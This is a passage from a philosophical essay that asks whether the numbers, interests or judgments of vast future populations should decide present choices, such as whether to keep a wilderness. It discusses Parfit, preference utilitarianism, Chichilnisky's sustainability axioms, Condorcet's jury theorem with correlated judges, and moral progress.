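Parfit's comparison of two medical programmes gives a further reason to count contingent people. There is money for only one. The first would test pregnant women for a condition and treat it, so that 1,000 children escape a disability. The second would test women before they conceive and advise some to wait two months, so that 1,000 children without the disability are born instead of 1,000 different children with it. Parfit thought the programmes were equally good, but if contingent people have no stake, the first wins by 1,000 votes to none.

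The case for counting people whose existence depends on the vote is therefore quite strong. But anyone who counts them fully has to accept that a large enough population of barely happy people can outvote any smaller population.

### Verdicts that change with the choice

One could instead count the interests of whoever will actually exist. One drawback, seen earlier with Tännsjö's two policies, is that the result then depends on what we do, which philosophers call normative variance. Spencer defines it using *C*(*a*), the set of options that would be permissible if the agent chose *a*. There is normative variance if *C*(*a*) and *C*(*b*) differ for some available options *a* and *b*. He traces the idea to Carlson, who in *Consequentialism Reconsidered* (1995) credits Wlodek Rabinowicz with both the idea and the name.

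Spencer's simplest example is a choice about whether to create Joy, a woman who would have a happy life and affect nobody else. If we create her, she is an actual person, and existing is better for her, so we were obliged to create her. If we don't, no actual person is worse off, so either option was permissible. Spencer finds this acceptable because we do nothing wrong whichever we choose.

The theory behind this verdict is strong actualism, on which the evaluation of every option depends on how it affects the people who actually exist, now or later. The theory has a much stranger result when we must create one of two equally miserable people. It implies that whichever one we create, we should have created the other, so we would know in advance that our choice will be wrong.

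In *Violations of Normative Invariance* (2007), Bykvist argues that normative variance, where what people ought to do depends on what they do, is not paradoxical in itself. Broome finds it quite implausible. Spencer reports that Bykvist still rejects theories that make wrongdoing unavoidable in the way strong actualism does. Bykvist also argues that a theory is a poor guide to deciding if people have to know what they are going to do before they can find out whether it is right. Spencer's own solution is to deny that anything can be permissible only as long as nobody does it. He still allows options, like not creating Joy, that are permissible only if somebody chooses them.

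Caspar Hare named strong and weak actualism in *Voices from Another World* (2007). Weak actualism judges each option by how well it treats the people who would exist if we chose it. This removes the normative variance, but Roberts (2018) argues in *Modal Ethics* that neither kind of actualism can be right, using a case called Addition Plus. In Spencer's version, Ann can live alone with a welfare of 10, she can have 11 while Ben exists with only 1, or both can exist with 5 each. If Ann stays alone, both kinds of actualism imply that this was wrong, because she is the only person who counts and she could have had 11. Yet she could have had 11 only by leaving Ben with 1 when he might have had 5. Ben's interests seem to help explain why Ann may stay alone, even though he never exists.

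Hare likewise concludes that it sometimes matters how things would have gone for the person who would have been in your position, even if that person never exists. If so, restricting the electorate to actual people leaves out some interests that matter.

People would afterwards approve of whichever of Tännsjö's policies we chose, so we can avoid wrongdoing. For the same reason, their approval can't help us choose between the policies.

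### Values on the ballot

Arrhenius's theorem is about interests, but the democratic argument requires a result about values. He does not prove the following extension to values. Suppose each guardian angel votes for the outcome its charge's values favour, with one vote per person.

If someone exists in neither of two outcomes, neither can be better for them, and their angel's vote has no weight. In Arrhenius's theorem, therefore, adding a third outcome cannot change the result between the first two. Values are different, because people can have views about worlds that do not contain them. A forest lover might think it better for the forest to survive even if nobody like her is ever born. Broome's argument does not exclude her vote, because her judgment is not about what would be good for her.

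Suppose that a built-over future would contain 8 trillion people who favour building, and a forested future would contain 2 trillion different people who favour the forest. If all these possible people vote, building wins by 8 trillion to 2 trillion, and the 8 billion living people barely affect the result. Now somebody proposes another forested future, in which 20 trillion forest lovers live on other planets. If everyone who exists in any proposed future can vote on every question, the forest now wins the original contest by 22 trillion to 8 trillion, although the 20 trillion new voters exist in neither of the two futures being compared. A supporter of building could then propose a future with 100 trillion builders, and either side could always respond by proposing a larger population of its own supporters.

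The obvious remedy, giving votes only to people who exist in at least one of the two futures being compared, makes the more populous future win whatever it contains, provided each future's inhabitants approve of it. A person whose life is miserable would count against their future if votes were based on interests, but counts in its favour if votes are based on values and they believe in that future. For example, 8 trillion people whose painful fasting had made their lives not worth living would outvote 2 trillion healthy and contented people if the fasters thought their own world was nobler.

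A defender could also restrict the vote to actual people or to necessary people. If only actual people vote, whichever group our choice produces, builders or forest lovers, can approve of that choice afterward, so the rule again gives us no guidance beforehand. If only necessary people vote, the decision about the wilderness belongs almost entirely to people now alive. None of these rules gives the 8 trillion authority over us simply because they are numerous.

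### A population that is certain to exist

A defender of the democratic argument can fairly reply that the existence of some future people doesn't depend on the decision. Suppose a trillion people already live in a distant settlement that has lost contact with Earth, and we are deciding whether to send a device that will darken their sky in 50 years. Our decision has no effect on whether the people now living there exist. Putting the question to a vote didn't create them, and adding options to the ballot can't change their number. The objection from contingent existence therefore doesn't apply to them, and since their interests are at stake, they have as good a claim to a say as the farmers downstream of a diverted river.

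The reply also covers some cases where it is uncertain which people will exist. Suppose that every option leads to about 8 trillion descendants, at least 6 trillion of whom would favour building. Different choices would produce different people, but we could still say that our descendants, whoever they turn out to be, will favour building. Hare's idea that we should sometimes consider whoever would be in a given position makes this a natural way to count them.

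In the wilderness case, however, we can't assume that the majority would stay the same if we kept the forest. Anyone who appeals to the descendants' numbers would have to show that a similar population with a similar majority would exist either way. That is easier to show for the next few decades, when many of the people concerned will already have been born, than for the year 50,000.

Once people exist, they have the same claim as any living generation to decide the questions still open to them. If we keep a forest, our descendants can vote to build over it, but if we clear it, they may be able to do little except approve or regret what we did.

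## The aggregative argument: adding up what everyone wants

The aggregative argument doesn't need an electorate. It is about which future is better, whoever does the choosing, and it finds the answer by adding up what everyone wants. It has four steps:

1. One future is better than another if it satisfies more preferences, weighted by their strength and added up across everyone who ever lives.
2. People's preferences include their values, such as a wish that a forest should stand or that a city should replace it.
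3. If civilisation lasts, almost all preferences will belong to future beings.
4. Their values therefore determine which futures are best.

Step 1 comes from preference utilitarianism, the view that we ought to satisfy preferences as fully as possible, no matter whose they are. Whether step 4 follows depends on why satisfying a preference is good, and preference utilitarians disagree about that.

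### What makes a satisfied preference good

Suppose people want a rainforest to survive for its own sake, and it does. They have got what they wanted, and the rainforest is still there. In *Value Based on Preferences* (1996), Rabinowicz and Österberg disagree about which of these facts is valuable. Österberg takes the satisfaction reading of preference utilitarianism, on which the good thing is that people get what they want. Rabinowicz takes the object reading in *Värde grundat på preferens* (1996), a shorter essay in Swedish. On that reading, the good thing is whatever people want, in this case the survival of the forest.

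The object reading fits the way people usually think about what they want. A woman who campaigns for the forest cares about the forest, and she may not care whether one more of her wishes comes true. Rabinowicz borrows a related point from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century critic of hedonism. If someone's only wish were to have their preferences satisfied, they would have no other preferences to satisfy.

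There is also a simple reason for the satisfaction reading. As McNaughton and Garrard (1996) point out in a review of the joint paper, utilitarians care about how well people's lives go, and on one theory a life goes well when the person's preferences are satisfied. On this reading, the descendants' values count only as interests. The city has no value of its own, and descendants who think it nobler than the forest are wrong about why we should build it. So step 4 does not follow, even if the descendants' preferences decide what we should do.

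On the object reading, each preference endorses a state of affairs. Van Roojen (1996), another reviewer, suggests that this reading rests on the idea that people are the best judges of what is valuable, so we should defer to them. A preference then works like a vote on what is good, and the builders' votes can make the city itself good, as the aggregative argument requires. McNaughton and Garrard deny that this is utilitarianism, because it would make a forest valuable even in a world where nobody wanted it or benefited from it, provided that people in the actual world want forests to survive in such a world.

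The two readings are easy to confuse because their totals can look the same. *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden 2018) applies the distinction to what is good for a single person. The two readings may agree exactly about how well off somebody is while disagreeing about which things are good for them. Likewise, "the city satisfies the most preferences" could be true and "the city is what is good" false, even though the two claims can sound alike.

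On the object reading, preferences are hard to add up. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats everybody's desires as if they belonged to one person, so that many people's weak preferences can override one person's strong preference. Rabinowicz replies that even one person's aims don't combine like forces pulling on a rope. Somebody torn between ambition and friendship can't decide just by measuring which desire is stronger. When we adopt other people's preferences as our own, they stay separate in the same way, and there may be no way to reconcile them. This is a good answer to Rawls, but the aggregative argument needs a sum. If the preferences for building and for the forest don't add up, a majority of a thousand to one doesn't settle which is better.

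People's preferences can also rest on mistakes. Van Roojen thinks it would be better to count the preferences people would have if they were well informed and reasoned properly. This would not give a majority any authority. If everyone would then agree, one such person would be as good a guide as a trillion, and if they would still disagree, he thinks we should be relativists about value.

### Preferences made to order

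Step 1 implies that we can improve the world by creating new preferences and then satisfying them. Parfit tested this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines offering to make you addicted to a drug. Every morning you would wake up with an extremely strong desire for an injection, which he would always supply. Neither the desire nor the injection would be pleasant or painful, although going without the injection would soon hurt. Over 50 years you would satisfy about 18,000 strong desires that you would not otherwise have had. If satisfied desires add up, the addiction would greatly improve your life.

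Hardly anyone would accept the offer. Parfit took this to count against adding up separate desires. He found it more plausible to go by people's preferences about their lives as a whole, since most people would prefer a life without the drug. But this approach is little help to the aggregative argument, because a preference about how one's own life should go doesn't extend to a continent one will never visit, so the descendants' wish to build would not be counted.

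Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, proposes a more radical remedy he calls antifrustrationism. He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference. On this view, an addict who gets every injection is no better off than someone who never wanted one, and an addict who misses an injection is worse off.

This seems right about the drug but is hard to believe about whole lives. Imagine 8 trillion people who get everything they want, except that each once misses a bus. If satisfied preferences add nothing and frustrated ones count against a world, it would have been better if none of these people had lived. Someone could reply that satisfied desires for friendship add value while satisfied desires for injections do not. That is plausible, but then the value seems to come from friendship itself, and we need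 a standard of value other than counting preferences.

Preferences could also become very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that we can understand preferences as part of a convenient explanation of goal-directed behavior. On this view, a digital mind could have preferences whether or not it was conscious. A designer could make minds that want only something trivial, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist or for somebody to press a particular red button at least once.

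An obvious response is that such preferences shouldn't count. Some philosophers exclude unreasonable ones, such as an obsessive wish to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Others count a preference only if the person endorses having it, or if it comes with feelings like joy and stress. Shulman and Bostrom think a designer could probably meet these requirements. The minds could be glad that they care about stars. They could also want love, knowledge and achievement, which virtual reality might supply using very few resources.

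The object reading works better for the fourteen-star minds. What they endorse is already true and will stay true whatever we do with the wilderness, so their votes don't favour any option. On the satisfaction reading, each of them adds to the total by existing.

### The wilderness in numbers

Suppose everyone has one preference about the wilderness and all these preferences are equally strong. Each satisfied preference adds one point and each frustrated preference takes one away. Under antifrustrationism, only the frustrated preferences affect the score.

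In the first version of the case, the same 8 trillion descendants will exist whatever we do, and they all want to build. In the second, building leads to those 8 trillion people, while keeping the forest leads to 2 trillion different people who love it. The 8 billion people now alive want to keep the forest in both versions. The scores below are in billions.

| Who will exist | What counts | Build | Keep the forest | Better future |
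|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 8 trillion either way | Satisfied and frustrated preferences | 7,992 | −7,992 | Build |
| The same 8 trillion either way | Frustrated preferences only | −8 | −8,000 | Build |
| Depends on the choice | Satisfied and frustrated preferences | 7,992 | 2,008 | Build |
| Depends on the choice | Frustrated preferences only | −8 | 0 | Keep the forest |

If the descendants will exist anyway, both ways of counting favour building by a wide margin. Anyone who thinks that frustrating a preference is bad, and that remote preferences about forests and cities count at all, should therefore accept that numbers matter in this case.

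When the choice determines whether the builders will exist, the result depends on whether creating satisfied preferences adds value. If it does, the more populous future wins, as it did when possible people voted on their values. If it does not, the builders have no complaint about never existing, and the only frustrated preferences are those of the 8 billion people who would lose the forest.

The object reading faces a different problem in this version. Rabinowicz counts only actual preferences, because there are too many conflicting possible points of view, which might cancel each other out. He also accepts that what is valuable is relative to the preferences we treat as actual. But our choice determines which preferences will be actual, so this reading gives us no more guidance than asking actual people about Tännsjö's two policies.

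Even when the descendants are certain to exist, building the city may not give the highest score. Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy people's preferences by changing the facts or by changing what they want. If we could raise the 8 trillion descendants to love the forest, keeping it would score 8,008 billion, slightly more than building a city for descendants who want one.

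A planner who cared only about the score could do much better by creating a quadrillion fourteen-star minds. They would add a quadrillion points, 125 times as many as 8 trillion satisfied builders. If the only place for their computers were the wilderness, the highest-scoring future would have computers there instead of a forest or a city. Almost nobody who cared about the wilderness would have wanted this. The aggregative argument was supposed to give authority to the values of the 8 trillion, but the same reasoning can justify overriding their values as easily as ours.

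All these scores depend on the assumption that everyone's preferences are equally strong, which is hard to check. Researchers usually measure preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes so that the numbers match a person's choices, including choices between gambles. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, multiplying all of one person's numbers by a thousand would match that person's choices just as well, so we can't tell from choices alone whether a builder cares as much as a forest lover. Some methods solve this by giving everyone equal influence, but then a digital thermostat might count as much as a complex mind, and how strongly anyone felt would make no difference.

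### Many small wishes against a few large losses

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known objection to summing in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines that Jones, who works at a television station, is trapped under equipment that has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, we would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

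The wilderness could contain people in Jones's position. Suppose 5,000 people live in the forest and would lose their homes and their way of life if we built over it. Even if each of them lost a million times as much as a descendant would gain from the city, their losses would total only 5 billion units, against 8 trillion in favour of building. The sum would favour evicting them to satisfy people who mildly prefer fine buildings on a continent they will never see.

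A defender of summing can answer with a series of small steps. It seems better to let one person suffer Jones's shocks than to let a thousand people suffer very slightly milder ones, and better to let those thousand suffer than a million people whose shocks are slightly milder again. If we continue, we eventually reach an enormous number of people with a trivial annoyance, such as missing part of a football match. Anyone who sides with Jones must reject one of the steps, or deny that together they show it is better to let Jones suffer than to let all those people be annoyed. This is a serious difficulty, but many people are more confident that we should side with Jones than that every step is right.

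Scanlon's objection doesn't help the 8 billion much in the original case, where nobody lives in the forest. Their wish to keep it is no more like Jones's pain than the descendants' wish to build is. Someone could agree with Scanlon that many small claims don't add up to outweigh a large one, and still let the greater number win when all the claims are small.

Summing over time can also require great sacrifices from people alive now. A small benefit to every later generation could outweigh any sacrifice if there were enough generations. Economists have used this to argue for discounting, which reduces the weight of benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 5% a year, a benefit next year counts about 16,000 times as much as the same benefit 200 years from now.

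Parfit, in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, thinks this is the wrong remedy. If we believe that no generation has to make more than a certain sacrifice, we should say so and limit the sacrifice. Discounting could lead us to prevent a minor catastrophe soon instead of a major one much later, even when preventing the major one demands no extra sacrifice. Parfit's limit protects the living from ruin without treating later people as less important. But it would not protect a forest that the living could give up with little sacrifice.

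### The rights of people who are expected to exist

Another way to resist the aggregative argument is to give each future person's claims less force. *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future* (Floris, 2026) argues that distant future people already have rights against us, but less stringent ones than we have against each other. Floris calls them "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to exist. On this view, we can wrong them now by ignoring their claims, whatever happens later. If we spent money on trivial luxuries instead of preventing terrible climate damage two thousand years from now, we would wrong the people of that time even if a generation in between solved the problem.

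The argument that expected persons have weaker rights starts from the claim that being an expected person matters only because being a person matters, just as a chance to educate poor children matters only because educating them does. Floris holds that something valuable only for the sake of another thing is less valuable than that thing. Expected persons therefore have a lower moral status than existing people until they are born, when they will have the status we have now.

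Some future claims can still outweigh present ones. Floris thinks that protecting people in the distant future from severe climate damage should come before trivial benefits for us. But Floris thinks the living should come first if the same money could feed people who have long gone hungry and the interests on both sides were equally weighty.

The step from value to status is questionable. A chance to educate children may be worth less than educating them because the chance might come to nothing. That is a reason to give less weight to people who may never exist, but not to people who almost certainly will. Anyone who suffers from the climate damage will also be a full person when it happens.

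Floris's account doesn't by itself defeat the argument from numbers either. Floris quotes William MacAskill's estimate that there will be a million future people for every person alive today if our species survives for hundreds of millions of years at its present population per century. If we gave each future person's claim a thousandth of the weight of ours and added up the claims, future people would still outweigh us by a thousand to one. To prevent this, someone defending the claims of living people would also have to limit how claims are added up, as Scanlon does.

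Price (2024) argues in *Why We Should Negatively Discount the Well-Being of Future Generations* that we have reason to give future people's well-being more weight than our own, because moral progress will probably make them more deserving. The two papers differ on whether a distant person should count for less or more than one of us, and counting people can't settle that.

Floris's examples of rights are about food, a habitable climate and material resources, so they don't entitle either side to get its way in the original wilderness case.

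### Dictatorship of the present and of the future

Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, asked whether a rule for ranking futures could take both the present and the distant future into account. Her model has an endless series of generations. Each has a level of well-being between 0 and 1, so a future is a sequence α = (α₁, α₂, α₃, …). A rule *W* gives every sequence a score, which must rise if one generation becomes better off and the others stay the same.

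She then adds two axioms. The first is that the rule must not be a dictatorship of the present. A rule is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks one future above another, there is some generation after which no change to the lives of everyone born later, in either future, could reverse the ranking. The second is that the rule must not be a dictatorship of the future, which is a rule whose rankings no change to the lives of any finite number of generations could reverse.

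Suppose a society must choose between two policies. "Spend" gives the first three generations a well-being of 1 and every later generation 0.2. "Save" gives the first three generations 0.5 and every later generation 0.8. The first generation has a weight of ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on. The discounted sum multiplies each generation's well-being by its weight and adds the results.

| Rule | Spend | Save |
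|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 0.9 | 0.5375 |
| Long-run level | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Discounted sum plus long-run level | 1.1 | 1.3375 |
| Discounted sum plus half the long-run level | 1.0 | 0.9375 |

The discounted sum is a dictatorship of the present, because Spend would still win, by 0.875 to 0.5625, even if everyone from the fourth generation onwards had the best possible life under Save and the worst possible life under Spend. Judging only by the long-run level is a dictatorship of the future, since Save would win even if it reduced the first million generations to zero.

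Adding the two together avoids both dictatorships. Chichilnisky's rule has the form

*W*(α) = Σλ_gα_g + φ(α)

where λ_g is the weight of generation *g*. Every weight is positive and together they add up to a finite number. The term φ depends only on the very long run. If well-being settles down to a steady level, as it does under Spend and Save, φ is that level multiplied by a fixed weight. Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, proves that all rules satisfying her axioms have this form if they meet two further conditions. Small changes in well-being must not cause jumps in the score, and the rate at which the rule trades one generation's well-being against another's must not depend on how well off they are.

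If every generation counts equally, the weight of each one shrinks towards zero as the number of generations grows. With 100 generations, each has a hundredth of the total weight. In an endless future, ranking by the long-run average gives no weight to the present or any other finite stretch of time, and some pairs of futures can't be ranked at all. But the 8 trillion descendants are a finite number, so counting them equally would still leave us a little weight.

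Other rules also have drawbacks. One rule, modelled on Rawls's theory of justice, ranks futures by their worst-off generation, so it ignores improvements for any other generation. Chichilnisky's rule doesn't treat all generations alike, since with the weights in the example, swapping the first generation's level of well-being with the second's can change the score. Her axioms also don't determine how much the long run should count. Save wins if the long-run level has a weight of 1, but Spend wins if it has a weight of ½, so anyone using the rule must already have a view about how much the distant future matters.

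The model also leaves out the number of people in each generation, on which the aggregative argument depends. Chichilnisky sets population growth aside, saying it makes "an explosive mix" with utilitarian analysis. Each generation has one level of well-being, whether it contains 8 billion people or a trillion, and we need those levels before the rule can rank anything. To apply the rule to the wilderness, we would first have to decide whether getting the city it wants makes a generation better off.

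## The epistemic argument: more judges and later judges

The democratic and aggregative arguments count what the descendants want. The epistemic argument treats their opinions as evidence. If 8 trillion people who have had thousands of years to think about it conclude that fine buildings are better than a forest, perhaps they have noticed something that we have missed. The argument has five steps:

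1. Some futures are better than others, whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. Each person, now or later, is more likely than not to judge correctly which of two futures is better.
3. The majority of a large group of such judges is more likely to be right than the majority of a small one.
4. Later judges also know more than earlier ones and have had longer to argue.
5. The descendants' verdict is therefore better evidence than ours, and where we disagree we should believe them.

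Step 3 is about how many judges there are, and step 4 is about when they live. These can vary independently, because a late population might be small and a large population might be ignorant.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the theorem behind step 3 in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that everyone has the same chance of choosing the correct answer, that this chance is above one half, and that whether one person is right is independent of whether anyone else is. The majority's chance of being right then rises as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

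If three voters are each right 51% of the time, at least two will be right with probability 0.51³ + 3 × 0.51² × 0.49, or about 51.5%, which is hardly an improvement. But a majority of 1,001 such voters is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to tosses of a coin slightly weighted towards the truth. In 1,001 tosses, the share of heads typically differs from 51% by about 1.6 percentage points, so it is quite often below half. In 10,001 tosses, it typically differs by only about half a point.

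With 8 billion independent voters, the chance of a wrong majority is already negligible, so a thousand times as many would make no practical difference. If the theorem applied to both populations, both majorities would almost certainly be right. But they disagree about the wilderness, so at least one population must not meet the theorem's assumptions.

### Judges who learned from the same source

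The assumption of independence is very hard to satisfy. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that their votes will still be correlated if the same causes influenced them. Suppose settlers on two planets have never exchanged a message, but all their ancestors learned to read from the same schoolbooks. If the schoolbooks contained a mistake about forests, people on both planets will tend to make it.

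Let *r* be the correlation between any two judges. It is 0 if one person's being right tells us nothing about whether the other is, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. When *n* judges are each right with probability *p*, the share of them who are right has a variance of

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For *m* independent judges, the variance would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the group is worth:

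*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

As the number of judges *n* grows, the equivalent number of independent judges *m* approaches but never passes 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits tend to be "remarkably low" for numerical estimates. *Odds Law* (2026) applies the same formula to majority votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent voters.

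At *r* = 0.01, no number of judges is worth more than 100 independent ones. A correlation that small would be hard to notice. If each person is right 51% of the time, learning that one is right raises the chance that another is right only to about 51.5%. But the correlation greatly affects a large group, as the last two columns show.

| Judges | Majority right (independent, 51% accurate) | Majority right (independent, 49% accurate) | Worth in independent judges if *r* = 0.01 | Majority right (*r* = 0.01, 51% accurate) |
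|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% | 1 | 51% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% | 50.5 | 56% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% | 91 | 58% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% | 99 | 58% |
| 8 trillion | almost 100% | almost 0% | just under 100 | 58% |

The last column uses a normal approximation from *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a paper about groups of language models that vote on answers. By these figures, the 8 billion people now alive are already equivalent to 99.999999 independent judges, and multiplying their number by a thousand adds about a millionth of a judge.

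Suppose people's shared upbringing makes each of them 55% accurate on 58 of every 100 questions and 45% accurate on the other 42. Each person is right about 51% of the time overall, and the correlation between any two of them is about 0.01. In a very large group, the majority will almost certainly be right on the 58 questions and wrong on the 42. Adding more people with the same upbringing makes this result more certain but leaves the majority's accuracy at about 58%.

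Inherited opinions can do more damage than the formula suggests. In a model the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls classical, each voter has some chance of copying an opinion leader. Suppose that each of the 8 trillion has a 3% chance of repeating what the founder of their civilisation thought, and otherwise judges independently with 51% accuracy. If the founder was wrong, each descendant is right only 49.5% of the time, and the majority will almost certainly be wrong too. The whole population is then only as reliable as its founder. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) derives a limit below which such influence cannot stop a large enough majority from succeeding. With two options and 51% accuracy, the limit is just under 2%.

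Real experts are often far more alike than this. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual sales of advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.6. They may have agreed partly because they were right, but if their errors were equally correlated, the thirteen were worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

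The descendants will also have values with many causes in common. They may all descend from a few thousand settlers and go to schools with the same curriculum. Their values may have spread because the people who held them had more children. Some digital minds may be identical copies of one another. We are also a common source of their values. They can't have copied their wish to build from us, since we want to keep the forest, but they may all have inherited it from one generation in between.

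A defender of the argument could reply that people spread over 73,000 years and perhaps many planets should be more varied than we are. If the correlation among their judgments were only 0.001, they would be equivalent to up to 1,000 independent judges, and their majority would be right about 74% of the time. This is fair, but it makes their variety the reason for trusting them, and a few thousand people from sufficiently separate traditions would be nearly as reliable.

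### When most people are wrong

If people are wrong more often than right, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer. Eight trillion independent voters who were each right 49% of the time would be almost certain to choose the worse future.

The philosopher David Estlund thinks that people can easily do worse than chance. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he explains that their views are more or less systematic, so if the system is bad they may be wrong again and again. In a thoroughly racist society, for example, most voters could be wrong about nearly every question involving race. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that an arbitrarily chosen sequence of voters will almost surely fail to behave as Condorcet described, unless the more competent ones have more weight. Real voters are not an arbitrary sequence, but anyone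 who appeals to the theorem has to give some reason to think those voters are better than chance.

The distribution of competence also matters. Three jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach the correct majority verdict about 78% of the time. *More, better or different?* (2024) compares them with a jury of two people who are always right and one who is right 10% of the time. The second jury has the same average accuracy, but its majority is always right. If the correlation between people's judgments (*r*) is 0.01, a single person who is right 60% of the time is a better guide than the majority of 8 trillion people who are each right 51% of the time. So if future people are better judges, their greater knowledge would be a better explanation than their number.

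### Improvement or mere change

The case for later judges starts from past moral errors. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah observed that common-sense ethics once endorsed horrible things, such as slavery and bans on homosexuality. In response, the writer Holden Karnofsky asks in *Future-proof ethics* (2022) how we could make decisions that will still look good after a great deal of future moral progress. If our ancestors would have been wise to listen to us about slavery, perhaps it would be wise for us to listen to our descendants.

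Several readers who commented on *Future-proof ethics* thought this reasoning circular. We see progress because morals have moved closer to our own, but a devout Christian from 1400 who visited a modern city might see only decline. *Whither Moral Progress?* similarly argues that a chart of the differences between past and present morality would show them shrinking steadily, which someone could mistake for improvement. In the same way, a man who wandered around a town at random and ended up in a café could look back and see that he had, on the whole, been getting closer to it, though he was never looking for it.

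Karnofsky answers in a second essay, *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*. He counts as moral progress only changes that the reader would regard as progress for some good reason, for instance because they bring us closer to an objective truth or result from better knowledge and reasoning. He wants to make choices that will look good after our ethics have "improved", not merely "changed". The distinction is sensible, but it weakens step 4. The descendants' opinion is good evidence only if the process that led to it was an improvement, and the fact that their opinion comes later doesn't show that it was.

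One commenter gives reasons for trusting later periods anyway. People stopped burning witches because they stopped believing in them. Later generations also know how earlier experiments, including Nazism, turned out. And the changes don't look random, because rights have spread to wider and wider groups. Another commenter replies that moral concern has also narrowed, since most people no longer care about the wishes of ghosts and ancestors. The first answers that we stopped considering ghosts because we learned they don't exist. That seems right, and it suggests that a moral change is more likely to be an improvement if we can identify the mistake people stopped making.

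It is less clear how many past wrongs were due to mistakes. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* raises the worry that people regularly do what they know is wrong. If many slave owners knew that slavery was wrong, abolition shows that later people behaved better, but it is weaker evidence that they were better judges. Improvement since then has also not been steady. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on progress says that world wars and colonial conquests made the Enlightenment's confidence seem naïve. In a letter that Reason quotes, Martin Luther King wrote that "time itself is neutral" and rejected the idea that its flow cures all ills.

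### What makes some judges better than others

Later people could be better judges for at least three reasons. They may know more, for example about what animals feel or what happened to other continents after people built over them. They may have heard more arguments, including ones that expose contradictions in our beliefs. And they may be freer to disagree, which Estlund considers crucial for a society to discover and correct its errors.

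None of these depends on how many people there are. Imagine a town of 10,000 whose people have studied forests for centuries and criticise each other freely, and an empire of 8 trillion where speaking against the builders is a crime. If they disagreed about the wilderness, we could reasonably trust the town rather than the empire. The empire's unanimity would be poor evidence, because we would expect it whether or not building was a good idea.

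Good arguments often have few supporters at first. Jeremy Bentham, who died in 1832, opposed slavery and favoured equal rights for women and the legalisation of homosexual acts. He had the same reasons when almost everybody disagreed with him as his views have now that millions share them. (Being a utilitarian like Bentham was no guarantee. A reader of *Future-proof ethics* points to James Fitzjames Stephen, a utilitarian judge who attacked John Stuart Mill's defence of women's rights.)

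A bigger population will plausibly make more discoveries, because it has more people looking. But once somebody has found a good argument for building, the evidence lies in the argument, and a trillion people who accept it on trust add very little. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) distinguishes the effect of discussion on each voter's chance of being right from its effect on how much votes depend on one another. If people persuade each other of something true, the majority may become more reliable even though its members have become less independent.

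We also face the practical difficulty that we can only predict the descendants' verdict. If we expect them to favour building because of some argument we already know, we can examine that argument ourselves. If we have no idea why they would favour it, we have little reason to be confident that they would, or that the change would be an improvement.

### Tännsjö's epistemic model

Tännsjö distinguishes two defenses of democracy. On the aggregation model, voting is an impartial way of adding up people's interests, while on the epistemic model it is a way of finding the right answer. Drawing on Condorcet, he says the epistemic model works only if there is a right answer, people can be brought to aim for it, and on average they do better than chance.

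He thinks decisions about the future call for the epistemic model because of the problems with representing people whose existence depends on the vote. In his view, we should stop trying to give future people a vote and instead try to get the present generation to choose "morally correct solutions".

This model treats votes as evidence, but it doesn't favour the more numerous descendants, because the voters are the people alive now. A proxy can't add the descendants' evidence to ours either, because no proxy knows what they will discover.

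Tännsjö admits that he has not worked out how to make the model reliable, but he suggests one way to settle who should belong to an electorate. Fifteen people chosen at random would decide by majority vote who should draw up the constitution, perhaps repeating the procedure a few times. If each were right 51% of the time, the majority would be right only about 53% of the time, so the suggestion relies on people being considerably better judges than that. It still fits the rest of his view, since a small group can do well if its members are careful and well informed.

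### Knowing better and being in charge

Even if our descendants are better judges, it doesn't follow that they have a right to decide. Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly what is wrong with you, but the right to operate comes much more from your consent than from the doctor's expertise.

Political authority rarely rests on consent, so Estlund looks for another basis. He thinks a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to everyone except those whose objections we can disregard, such as people who want to dominate another race. Expertise usually fails this test because people reasonably disagree about who has it. If the wise should always rule, then whoever holds the true religious beliefs should rule over people who reasonably doubt those beliefs.

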